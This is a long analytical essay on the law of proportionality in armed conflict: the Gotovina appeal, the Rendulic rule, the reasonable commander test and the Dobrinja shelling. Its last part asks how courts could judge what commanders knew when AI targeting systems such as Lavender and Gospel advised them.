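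Drawing the circles as large as possible isn't a solution either. Ten circles with a 200-metre radius cover at most about 1.3 square kilometres, but with a 400-metre radius they can cover up to about five. In a small town this could include most of the streets, so even random shelling would look as if the gunners had aimed at military targets.

### The acquittal

The appeal judges disagreed about what followed from the error. Judges Theodor Meron, Patrick Robinson and Mehmet Güney held that, without an established margin of error, they could not rule out that the army had aimed every shell at a legitimate target. A wider margin might explain the impacts far from any target, and the impacts might have been scattered around Knin because the targets were.

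The ICTY majority also thought the trial judges had been wrong to rule out moving targets in Knin. The army had 22 artillery observation points in the mountains, Serb tanks and trucks had driven past the UN compound on the second day, and a shell had hit the police car. The prosecution had to exclude the possibility that the shells were aimed at moving targets, and the majority thought it had not. But for the other three towns, all five judges accepted the finding that there was no evidence of moving targets.

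The majority then asked whether the remaining evidence could support the conviction by itself:

- The passage about the towns in the order of 2 August was short and did not explicitly call for unlawful attacks.
- Gotovina's remark at Brioni could have described what his forces were able to do, not what he planned.
- The artillery reports were sometimes incomplete or in code.
- Many of the eyewitnesses in Knin had little artillery training, and some might have mistaken shelling outside the town for shelling inside it.
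- The trial judges had called the attack on Martić disproportionate without a concrete assessment of its military advantage or any finding about casualties.

The trial judges had treated the reports and eyewitness accounts as inconclusive until they combined them with the analysis of the impacts. The majority held that without that analysis, no reasonable court could find the shelling unlawful beyond reasonable doubt, and an unlawful plan was no longer the only reasonable inference from the evidence. All the convictions depended on that plan. The court ordered the immediate release of Gotovina and Mladen Markač, a police commander whom the trial judges had convicted as part of the same plan.

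The majority did not decide whether the army should have used such weapons on a town. The trial judges had noted that they would have had to consider whether anyone could lawfully fire such inaccurate weapons at specific targets inside a town if the shells had strayed by up to 700 metres. A large margin of error makes it harder to prove that a commander aimed at civilians, but also harder to defend the choice of weapon.

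### The dissents

Judge Carmel Agius objected that the majority had taken an "overly compartmentalised and narrow view". It had set aside the impact evidence because of the radius, then dismissed every other piece of evidence as ambiguous without the impacts. He thought the question was whether a reasonable court could have convicted on all the evidence together. That evidence included an order to put towns under fire, Gotovina's boast at Brioni, witnesses who described shells landing all over Knin, and at least 900 projectiles on a town where the judges had found no resistance.

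Agius also argued that the estimates of accuracy were still valid even though the 200-metre figure was not. The largest margin of error any witness had given was 400 metres, for a first shot. Shells near the cemetery in Knin and at two factories in Benkovac had landed about 700 metres from the nearest target, and one at a house in Gračac had landed about 800 metres away. He accused the majority of raising the margin of error "ad infinitum", so that hardly any pattern of impacts could ever prove an indiscriminate attack.

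This argument is strongest for the three towns where even the majority accepted that there was no evidence of moving targets. A miss of 700 or 800 metres there implies either an error about twice the highest estimate or another cause, such as a defective shell. The defence had suggested malfunctions and negligence, which could account for a few shells, and only a few landed that far away. Leslie had also described the acceptable error, not the largest possible one. The distant impacts are therefore reasons for suspicion, but weak support for a finding that a general ordered his army to shell whole towns.

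Agius also pointed out a contradiction in the majority's use of the police car. He asked how gunners who could hit a moving vehicle had missed fixed targets, whose coordinates they had, by hundreds of metres. They may have hit the car by luck, but then the hit isn't evidence that they were aiming at vehicles.

Judge Fausto Pocar, the other dissenter, described the 200-metre standard as a generous presumption in Gotovina's favour, since Konings and Rajčić had given much smaller margins of error. He criticised the majority for rejecting it without saying what should replace it, and asked whether the right distance was 400 metres, 100 or zero. But the majority had no better evidence on accuracy than the trial judges, so any new figure would have been no better supported. Pocar's alternative of sending the case back to the trial judges to apply a correct standard makes more sense.

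### What the military experts said

Many lawyers with military experience disliked the trial judgment. Corn (2012), in *Amicus Brief Challenging the ICTY's Ruling on Distinction in Gotovina*, wrote that it had stunned him, because the judges had accepted nearly every target as lawful and then convicted because of about 4% of the impacts. He inferred that the evidence had established lawful aim for the other 96%, which the judges had not found. Fifty out of 900 is closer to 6%, and Corn's reading assumes the army aimed lawfully with every shell that nobody could locate. The judges said that a considerable portion of the impacts they could locate were on civilian objects or areas.

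Corn and 11 other experts submitted a brief to the appeal judges. Ina Vukic's *Operation Storm, Croatia, August 1995* (2012), a post on a blog sympathetic to Gotovina, quotes their view that the 200-metre standard was "fundamentally inconsistent with the realities of operational employment of artillery". The judges refused to admit the brief. According to IWPR, they were not convinced it would help them. SENSE, a news agency that followed the trials, reported that they also faulted the experts for not disclosing that Corn had testified for the defence. But before the hearing, the judges asked both sides to address whether the 200-metre standard was an error.

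Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012) criticized an expert report whose summary said that the trial judgment "rests entirely on" the finding of a direct attack on civilians in Knin. That summary leaves out the other three towns, and the trial judges had also relied on the Brioni meeting and on Croatian policies that kept Serbs from returning. The experts had a stronger case about the radius, since even the dissenting judges agreed that the trial judges had erred on it.

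The 200-metre figure lies between Rajčić's 75 and Leslie's 400, but that is not evidence of how often a gun misses. Any numerical threshold needs its own evidence, including one set for an AI system. For Knin, that evidence would have been test results or firing tables for each weapon at the distance it fired from, adjusted for the weather on those two days. The judges could then have set separate radii for the guns and the rocket launchers, and compared the number of shells that fell outside them with the number expected from chance alone.

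## Judging the decision as a reasonable commander would

After judges establish what a commander aimed at and what information he had, they may still have to decide whether he should have ordered the attack. The proportionality rule contains no formula for this, and a decision that made sense under fire can look foolish in a courtroom years later. Lawyers deal with both problems by asking whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. This test goes back to the case of a German general who burned down much of northern Norway. An attacker who fails it has broken the rule, but a conviction still requires a mental element such as recklessness.

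### Rendulic's retreat

Lothar Rendulic, a defendant in the Hostages trial at Nuremberg, commanded an army in Lapland when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944. The Finns gave the Germans fourteen days to leave. Rendulic's troops withdrew into the Norwegian province of Finnmark with Soviet forces behind them, removed most of the population and destroyed the housing, bridges and ports. The Soviet army never followed in the strength he had expected.

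The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. According to the UN War Crimes Commission, the judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well support a finding that no such necessity had existed. But they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He knew that the Russians had ships for a landing behind his lines, and two or three land routes into Norway. Cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and Germany had recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. The judges held that, on these facts, he could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was urgent.

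Rendulic still received a 20-year prison sentence for other crimes, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Lawyers now call the ban on second-guessing battlefield decisions the Rendulic rule.

The historical basis for Rendulic's acquittal is weak. In the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), Nobuo Hayashi summarises a book he co-edited on the case. Its historians found that Rendulic considered some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The plan for that wider devastation came from Josef Terboven, who ran the German occupation of Norway and feared that the government-in-exile would return to a liberated north. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day. By late November, Rendulic had good reason to think a Soviet invasion from the east unlikely, but the judges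 never asked whether the danger varied from place to place or week to week.

One exchange in the trial transcript, published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, came close to this problem. A witness said that "we" had not carried out the measures on "our own initiative" because of concern for Norwegians facing the winter. The questioner replied that a severe military necessity leaves no room for such concern. The witness answered, "Not every military necessity has to be carried out."

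The judgment also left it unclear how good a commander's reasons have to be. The phrase "honest judgment" could protect a commander who was sincere but foolish, but the judges also required facts that would justify the action after the commander had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". Hayashi reports that the law now requires an error to be both honest and reasonable, and argues that the ICC should apply the same condition to mistakes of fact.

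### The rule against hindsight

When states joined Additional Protocol I, several of them attached declarations about how to judge a commander's decisions. Verdragenbank's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the texts. They agree about hindsight but describe the relevant information differently:

- **Belgium (1986)** refers to relevant information that is then available and that "it has been feasible for him to obtain".
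- **Canada (1990)** refers to information "reasonably available" at the relevant time, and rules out judging the decision on anything that came to light later.
- **Australia (1991)** refers to the commander's assessment of information "from all sources, which is available to them at the relevant time".

Suppose a commander has an idle drone ten minutes from the target and doesn't send it. Under the Australian wording, he could argue that its pictures were not available to him. That argument is harder to make under the Belgian wording, because the court can ask what he could have obtained. Under either wording, he might still have breached the separate duty to verify the target.

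The rule limits the standard judges apply to the decision, but not the evidence they can hear. A prosecutor may use a report found in an archive twenty years later to show that it was on the commander's desk before the attack. The judges in Rendulic's case similarly relied on gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark as signs that his army had expected an attack.

Hayashi leaves open whether hindsight should count when it helps the accused. For example, if the Soviet army had attacked, burning the province would have slowed it down, whatever Rendulic's reasons. Hindsight probably should not count in assessing proportionality, because under the treaty only the "anticipated" advantage counts.

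### Why a commander and not a human rights lawyer

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and the ICTY prosecutor set up a committee to advise her on whether to investigate. In 2000 the committee recommended against it. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury, and it chose the weighting of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. It expected commanders from different armies to disagree about close cases, but thought reasonable commanders would agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

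Some writers credit the committee with inventing the phrase. Valentin Jeutner, in *Empathy at War*, traces it back at least to the 1970s.

A reasonable commander is a practical choice of standard because the rule has to guide people who plan attacks, and an experienced officer can judge better than a lawyer what destroying a particular bridge would achieve. But proportionality also requires weighing that military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and military training gives an officer no special insight into how much a civilian's life should count.

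In 2003, the ICTY judges in *Galić* worded the test differently, asking whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties, if that person made reasonable use of the available information. This hypothetical person faces the same circumstances as the officer but need not share an officer's values. The judges added that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that civilians were the real target.

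### What the test asks

The test puts the reasonable person in the position of whoever made the decision. Henderson and Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that "reasonable military commander" describes the standard, not the person who must meet it. The Protocol's duties fall on everyone who plans, decides upon or executes an attack, so a lieutenant who calls in a strike cannot object that he was not a commander.

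The time and equipment available also matter. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) contrasts deliberate targeting, where staff can estimate the harm carefully, with decisions made in the heat of battle. The same rule applies to both, but an officer under fire is expected to have less information. This allowance for his situation should not excuse indifference to the people in the building.

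A commander is judged on the information available to him, even if he refused to read it. Walter Kuntze, another defendant in the Hostages trial, claimed that he had never heard of Jews and Gypsies being collected in camps in his area. According to the UN War Crimes Commission, the judges treated him as having known because of the reports sent to him.

A decision is harder to judge when the organisation holds information that it does not share with the person deciding. Hayashi describes Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale's argument that drone operators would struggle to check all the data behind a target, some of which they cannot see. Whether an operator's belief was reasonable may then depend on how people further up the chain of command reached their conclusions. If those people were careless, the operator may have acted reasonably even though the army as a whole did not.

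Judges also have to consider how good the information was. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, the remaining uncertainty and alternative explanations. An officer who reads "enemy barracks" at the top of a report has less excuse for relying on that label if the next line attributes it to a single informant with a grudge.

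The duty to seek more information comes from the rule on feasible precautions, while the *Galić* formula covers how the attacker used the information. Canada's declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. A ten-minute check is easier to demand when the target is a building that will still be there afterwards than when it is a rocket launcher about to fire.

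Hayashi writes that attackers who err because they failed to check the available information act unreasonably and in bad faith. The duty to verify implies that they act unreasonably, but "bad faith" seems too strong for an exhausted officer who forgot to make a call.

A decision passes the test if a reasonable commander could have made it, even if most would not have. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, quoted in the *Galić* judgment, an officer who has reason to hesitate should let the interests of the civilian population prevail, although at trial doubt favours the accused.

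### The football match in Dobrinja

On 1 June 1993, residents of the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja held a football tournament in a car park about 300 metres from the front line. Six-storey apartment blocks on three sides and a hill on the fourth hid the car park from the Bosnian Serb forces. About 200 people came to watch, including many children. Shortly after ten in the morning, during a penalty kick, a mortar shell landed among the players, and a second followed within seconds. The ICTY judges found that the explosions killed more than ten people and injured about 100.

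A report by the local Bosnian army brigade counted six soldiers and five civilians killed, and 55 soldiers and 32 civilians wounded. By that count, soldiers made up 61 of the 98 casualties (62%), although the brigade's commander testified that the split was roughly even. The soldiers were off duty and unarmed, and the judges described the crowd as engaged in a civilian activity. But a soldier who is not wounded, sick or captured remains a lawful target even while watching football, so the soldiers' presence was relevant to judging the attack.

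Galić's lawyers suggested that the gunners had aimed at a nuclear shelter about 100 metres away, which soldiers may have used, or at trenches in the area. The majority rejected both possibilities because mortar shells could do little or no damage to a nuclear shelter, and the second shell had landed no closer to either supposed target than the first.

The defence also argued that Serb soldiers might have heard the cheering and mistaken it for infantry preparing to attack. The majority found it too improbable that soldiers would have drawn this conclusion, because troops preparing an attack would not normally reveal themselves by making noise.

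The attack was unlawful under either of the two remaining possibilities. The gunners may have fired into a residential area at random, without taking feasible precautions to verify a target. Or they may have known about the match and wanted to hit the soldiers, but an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

There was no evidence that the gunners knew about the match, so the majority treated the incident as indiscriminate shelling, partly because Serb forces had often shelled the neighbourhood before. Judge Nieto-Navia dissented on this incident. The statement about proportionality was hypothetical, although the ICTY's summary of the case presents it as a finding about the attack "when planned".

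Even as a hypothetical, the conclusion is less obvious than the word "clearly" suggests. Two witnesses estimated that soldiers made up between 20% and 50% of the crowd, which would mean 40 to 100 soldiers and 100 to 160 civilians. The judges did not discuss the military value of putting those soldiers out of action, or how many civilian casualties would have been too many. A stronger argument would have been that the same soldiers would soon be back at the front, where an attack would put far fewer children at risk.

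### Few courts have decided the question

Henderson and Reece complain that the case law offers little help. The judges in *Kupreškić*, an earlier ICTY case, stated the proportionality rule but did not need to analyse it in detail. The judges in *Galić* applied it with almost no explanation.

The clearest attempt concerned the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in November 1993. The trial judges in *Prlić* found that the bridge was essential to the Bosnian army's front-line units and that its destruction cut off practically all their supplies. They also found that it reduced deliveries of food and medicine to civilians and had a "very significant psychological impact" on the city's Muslims. A majority concluded that the civilian harm was disproportionate, but Judge Jean-Claude Antonetti dissented.

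Henderson and Reece think this was wrong. The rule counts civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so they would leave out distress and inconvenience. They accept that a shortage of food or medicine may kill people, and that such indirect harm counts if the attacker should expect it, but the judges had not identified any such deaths or injuries. They also object that the judges listed the military advantage and the civilian harm without really comparing them.

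Their objection about distress is open to dispute. Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although she accepts it is hard to measure. The missing comparison is a more serious problem, because the rule requires comparing the two sides.

The appeal judges held that because the bridge was a military target, its destruction could not in itself count as wanton destruction without military necessity. Judge Fausto Pocar dissented. The appeal succeeded on that point, and the court did not address the arguments about proportionality.

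The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes the case law on targeting as "scarce and sketchy", and notes that outsiders rarely get the military information they need to assess an attack. Prosecutors also have little reason to argue that the harm was excessive when they can prove, as in Dobrinja, that the attackers had no identifiable target.

Military practice does not clarify how many civilian deaths the law allows. Gillard found that manuals mostly repeat the treaty or give extreme examples, and that details of real decisions are often classified. Public rules are often stricter than the law, so an army that follows them does not reveal how many deaths it thinks the law would allow. NATO set a "zero civilian casualty allowance" for its campaign in Libya, and a 2010 directive in Afghanistan required commanders approving strikes to determine that no civilians were present.

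### Do experts agree?

Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts apply the rule consistently. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war. They also surveyed 234 military officers and a group of laypeople. CFHU identifies the officers as American and Israeli. Participants judged dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of hitting a legitimate military target.

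The study *Unreliable Protection* (2020) measured convergence (how closely experts agreed with one another), sensitivity (whether answers responded to relevant factors), and robustness (whether participants resisted biases). Academics and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the laypeople, but neither group of experts reached reasonable convergence. The researchers concluded that this casts doubt on the protection civilians receive even when armies try to follow the rule.

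Some invented numbers show why this matters for the reasonable commander test. Ten officers each state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept to destroy the same headquarters:

| Officer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deaths accepted | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Six of the ten officers would refuse to order a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, and four would order it. A court that looked for the typical view would set the limit at about ten deaths and call the strike excessive. A court that asked whether any of these officers could have ordered it would set the limit at 100, the tenth officer's limit. It might dismiss that officer as unreasonable, but it would need a reason beyond the other nine's disagreement.

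A survey cannot reproduce a real headquarters, where officers have legal advisers, colleagues and detailed estimates of the damage, and so may agree more often. But if they agree because a political directive has set the limit, their agreement is weak evidence that the legal test is clear.

Good sensitivity with poor convergence means that experts respond sensibly to the importance of a target or the number of people at risk but disagree about how many deaths a given advantage justifies. They should therefore find it easier to compare two ways of attacking the same target than to judge whether a single attack is excessive. This difference would matter to anyone trying to write the test into software.

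### Too deferential, or empty?

Critics make two complaints about the test. One is that it lets soldiers set the standard by which they are judged. David Luban, whom Jeutner cites in *Empathy at War*, describes two legal cultures, one that starts from military necessity and another that starts from human dignity. Choosing a military commander as the standard seems to favour the first. Rendulic would have approved of that choice, since he later complained about having to justify himself to people who, by their own admission, had not "the slightest idea of war".

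Henderson and Reece distinguish the standard from the person it applies to, which answers part of this complaint. Neither the accused's own opinion nor his army's usual practice settles the matter, because judges decide what a reasonable commander could have done. But the judges still need some way to value civilian lives, which the distinction doesn't provide.

Jeutner sees the test as an exercise in taking another person's perspective, which raises the question of whose perspective to take. In *The Reasonable Person on the Battlefield* (2024), he notes that people empathise more easily with those close to them, so a commander may give less weight to civilians on the other side. Power also makes it harder to take someone else's perspective, and he thinks this affects judges as well as commanders.

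The wording in *Galić* deals with this complaint better than the NATO committee's does. It allows for the officer's limited time and information without assuming that a military career is the right training for valuing civilian lives.

The other complaint is that the test has no real content. *Proportionality in Customary International Law* reports that some commentators consider the principle "irretrievably vague", but argues that combat varies too much for any single detailed definition to work. A follow-up to the survey, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), doubts that experts who disagree so widely can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character rather than on finding the correct number.

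That might help to train officers, but a court would struggle to use it, because knowing whether a commander is callous or conscientious doesn't establish whether a particular strike was proportionate. The NATO committee's reply to the criticism of vagueness is more useful in a trial. If reasonable commanders agree about the worst cases, judges can convict in those and acquit in the rest.

This is less help to a staff officer who has to decide tonight whether fifteen deaths are too many, and a court cannot give that officer much of an answer afterwards either. The court can more reliably examine whether the officer read the reports, questioned a doubtful source and used the available time to check.

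## Working out what a commander knows when an AI system advises

Neither the ICTY nor the ICC has judged a commander who relied on an AI decision-support system, so lawyers have to reason from cases where the evidence was letters, briefings and complaints. Judges could read that evidence, but a targeting system may reduce thousands of images and intercepted calls to a marker on a map and a score out of 100. The officer who approves a strike has seen the marker and the score, and a court would have to decide how much else the officer knew.

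### Recommendations and unread warnings

The AI system's recommendation is the easy part to assess. Once it is on a commander's screen, it is available in the same way as a staff report, because nothing in the tribunals' tests depends on who or what produced the information. The *Čelebići* judges accepted any written or oral information available to a superior, and the *Galić* judges asked whether an attacker made reasonable use of the information available.

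A commander's knowledge is harder to establish when the warning is inside the AI system. Suppose the system recommends striking a warehouse and displays a score of 92%. A second page shows that the latest image is seven months old and that a clinic has since registered at the address. The officer approves the strike without opening that page.

Under *Galić*, the officer's belief that the building was military may not count as reasonable, because the officer could have opened the contrary information with one click. The prosecution would still have to show that the officer at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians, and someone who skips a page in a hurry may not have thought about that risk. At the ICC, a warning that the officer never read cannot by itself prove that the officer was aware of its contents. It would help the prosecution mainly if other evidence showed that the officer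 expected contrary information and avoided reading it.

The ICTY's rule that a superior need not have read a report does not fill this gap, because it concerns information about crimes by subordinates. A note about a clinic is not such information, though a notice that operators were approving strikes after five seconds each might be.

Much also depends on where the warning was:

| Location of the warning | How a court might treat it |
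|---|---|
| On the approval screen | Strong evidence that the officer knew, unless the screen was too crowded to read |
| On a page the officer could open | Available under the ICTY's test, but weak proof of awareness at the ICC |
| Hidden because of a display setting | Evidence mainly about whoever chose the setting |
| In data that only engineers could search | Information that the organisation held, and that the officer probably did not |

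Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, found that armed forces struggle to interpret confidence scores, which indicate how likely an output is to be accurate. Some have experimented with setting score thresholds in advance so that users reject the system less often. Whoever sets such a threshold may also be deciding which signs of uncertainty other people see.

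AI systems can also increase what a commander is expected to know. The Lieber Institute article *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by an American artillery officer, starts from the US military's rule that combatants must assess the available information in good faith. It asks whether an officer breaks that rule by failing to understand or use a system designed to reduce uncertainty. The law does not require an army to buy such a system or an officer to accept its recommendations, but the article concludes that commanders who have one must learn how it works.

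That seems fair when the army has trained the officer and there is time to look. But a system can display more than anyone could read before the decision. "Available" has to mean what a person could have found in the time they had. Otherwise an army could shift the blame to its junior officers by giving them access to everything.

### Relying on advice without seeing the reasons

Officers have long relied on analysts whose sources they could not see. But an officer can ask an analyst how sure they are and why, and a court can later call the analyst as a witness. Neither is possible with many AI systems. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Denmark's defence policymakers, that users of an opaque system cannot trace how it reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended.

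A good track record can partly make up for this. Doctors rely on blood tests without following the chemistry, because someone has measured how often the tests are wrong. But the error rate has to be measured in conditions similar to those in which the system is used. Wolf gives the example of software trained on data in which most of the fighters belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat signs of the first group's ethnicity as signs of being a fighter. If an army then uses it in a region where the civilians also belong to the first group, the old test results will overstate its reliability.

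Users may not notice an AI system's error if it fits what they already believe. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) describes a system that detects threats from the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian as a threat because the training data didn't include that person's gait, and an officer who also finds the movement suspicious will have no reason to question the result.

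Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes a test of whether an operator understands an AI system well enough, and it requires no knowledge of the code. The operator should be able to explain what data the system uses, roughly how it gets from the data to a target, and what it cannot do, such as tell a weapon from a shovel. This is a sensible minimum, but whether officers can meet it depends on what the army tells them. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders information about a system's training, testing and risks.

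Klonowska warns that confidence scores do not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt. A score of 92% might measure how closely a building resembles warehouses in the training images, which has little to do with whether soldiers are using it today. She argues that commanders must ask whether relying on the system is reasonable in the particular situation. Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander who has reason to doubt a system's reliability must stop using it, even if headquarters has ordered its use.

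### What an attacker can feasibly check

The duty to take feasible precautions applies before anyone reviews the system's output. Wolf divides the use of these systems into stages, each of which can introduce a mistake. People decide which groups the law allows them to attack, then choose a method for classifying individuals and the features it will look for. The system classifies someone, and a human confirms or rejects the result. Finally, somebody has to find that person and may find the wrong one.

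The choice of features is especially important when fighters wear no uniform. An army may then combine several weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. These signs make it more likely that a person belongs to an armed group, but none of them makes anyone a lawful target.

On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. The first precaution he suggests is measuring how often the system is wrong, because the value of any further check depends on the error rate. If two nominations in ten are wrong, halving the errors spares one person in every ten nominated. If one in 100 is wrong, halving the errors spares one in 200, and a long delay is harder to justify.

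Someone must also decide how closely a person has to match the features. In one of Wolf's illustrations, people who match all of them are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of the fighters match all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 fighters. Requiring a full match produces 505 names, five of them wrong, and misses 500 fighters. Now suppose a looser requirement finds 800 fighters, but 10% of the names it produces are wrong. The list then has 889 names, 89 of them wrong. Of the 384 names added by the looser requirement, 84 are wrong, so only 78% of the added names are right. An officer who knows only that the whole list is 90% accurate will be too confident about the added names.

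Wolf thinks it unlikely that the human reviewer, who is the last check, could reconstruct the whole classification in the time available. The reviewer can look at some of the data and judge whether the result seems right, or check something the system did not consider. If a list of 1,000 names contains 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 60 without wrongly rejecting anyone, 40 mistakes remain among 940 names, or about 4%. If they catch only ten, about 9% of the remaining names are mistakes. A court therefore learns little from knowing that a human approved every target unless it also knows how many mistakes the reviewers usually caught.

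### One hundred mistakes among a thousand targets

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 people as enemy fighters, and reliable tests have shown that 10% of its nominations are wrong. The commander knows this figure, has no practical way to check further, and approves strikes on all 1,000 people. Each is 90% likely to be a fighter, but about 100 will be civilians. If the errors are independent, the chance that none are civilians is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵.

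Under the ICTY's test, the commander accepted the risk of hitting civilians, so the result depends on whether a reasonable person could have taken each victim for a combatant. No tribunal has set a percentage for this, but at 90% the commander would probably be acquitted over any single strike. If there was time for a ten-minute check that would have caught 60 of the mistakes, however, a reasonable person would not have relied on the unchecked list, and the commander could be convicted.

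At the ICC, a charge of directing attacks against civilians would probably fail, because this commander meant to hit fighters every time. The prosecution would have a better argument for murder, because the commander intends to kill everyone on the list and knows that about 100 of them are civilians. The commander doesn't know which ones, but that is not always an excuse. For example, someone who posts 1,000 parcels, knowing that 100 contain bombs, is a murderer even without knowing who will open them.

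But the sender of the parcels has no right to kill anyone, whereas the commander may lawfully attack the 900 fighters. If knowing that some mistakes would happen were enough for guilt, careful armies would be guilty too. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a campaign against 10,000 targets would produce about ten mistakes, and at least one would be virtually certain. Guilt would then depend on how long the war lasted, however carefully the army chose each target. A known error rate is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, which makes it more useful under the ICTY's test than under the ICC's.

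The commander's knowledge can also change during the campaign. Suppose that after 200 strikes, damage assessments show that 60 of the people targeted were civilians, when the tests had predicted about 20. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the commander can no longer rely on the 90% figure, and a court would judge the remaining 800 strikes differently.

An honest commander may also misunderstand the figure. Suppose a city of a million people contains 20,000 fighters, and the system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. Its list would have 18,000 correct names and 9,800 wrong ones, so about 35% of the names would be wrong. The developer could truthfully report a 1% error rate, and the commander could take that to mean that 99% of the names were right. A court would have to establish what the rate measured and what the commander thought it measured before treating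 it as something the commander knew.

In some campaigns, the deaths of targets' relatives may be a bigger issue than wrong names. If the strikes hit people at home and each one kills two relatives, that adds about 2,000 deaths, which the commander can foresee whether or not the names are right. The prosecution would not need the error rate to prove that the commander knew about those deaths, but it would still have to prove that they were excessive.

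### The reports about Lavender and Gospel

The best-known public account of such a system is a report about Israel's war in Gaza that *+972 Magazine* published in April 2024. Wolf summarises its description of Lavender, a system that rated most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a threshold became a proposed target. A human operator then reportedly checked only whether the target was male. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a target reached home.

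*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) repeats further details from the press. According to these reports, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to 10% of the time, and a person spent about twenty seconds on each name at the identification stage. If the 10% applied to the whole list, that would be about 3,700 mistakes. But one source said the numbers kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

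Israel disputed the reports. According to Wolf, it replied that people verify targets within a wider process, as they would without AI. Wolf uses the *+972* account as an illustration without assuming that it is accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept.

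Gospel, the other Israeli system in the reports, recommends buildings and other fixed targets. Trabucco and Larsen, relying on press accounts, write that it could produce 200 targets in ten days, and that a group including a legal adviser, an intelligence officer and a munitions expert then considered each one. They also report that the chief of staff or his deputy had to approve strikes on individuals. That requirement is hard to reconcile with twenty-second checks on thousands of names, unless the accounts describe different stages or different periods of the war.

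The legal result depends on which account is right. If the only check was whether the target was male, it could catch a woman whom the system had flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man who shared a fighter's habits. A commander who knew about the 10% and still approved that procedure would be close to the reckless attacker in *Galić*. If analysts examined each name independently, Lavender's error rate is much weaker evidence about the final strikes. Even if the explanation from Kahn and colleagues is right, a court could still ask what the person who chose the level of confidence knew.

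Scharf and Bazzy also describe a case from late 2023 in which the software did little to obscure what commanders knew. Israel used an AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Military personnel warned that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. Their superiors approved the strike, which killed him and more than 125 civilians. The main evidence of what the commanders knew would be the warnings from their subordinates, although Scharf and Bazzy cite the case as an example of how AI complicates accountability.

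### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, leads people to act on bad advice or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. When the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the output. In a trial, that output would be evidence against a commander who claimed that all the available information pointed to a military aircraft.

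Few studies of how people use algorithmic advice have tested soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

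This is encouraging, but cadets who are less prone to bias than the public can still be biased. They were volunteers, 45% of the 529 invited, and completed an online survey that typically took 12 minutes. An officer reviewing the three-hundredth nomination of the night may behave differently. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque systems can together displace human judgment, even when a person formally makes the decision.

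Improving the software may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 50 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to study the next one closely. So reviewers of a 99% accurate system may catch a smaller share of its mistakes than reviewers of a 90% accurate one, though there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

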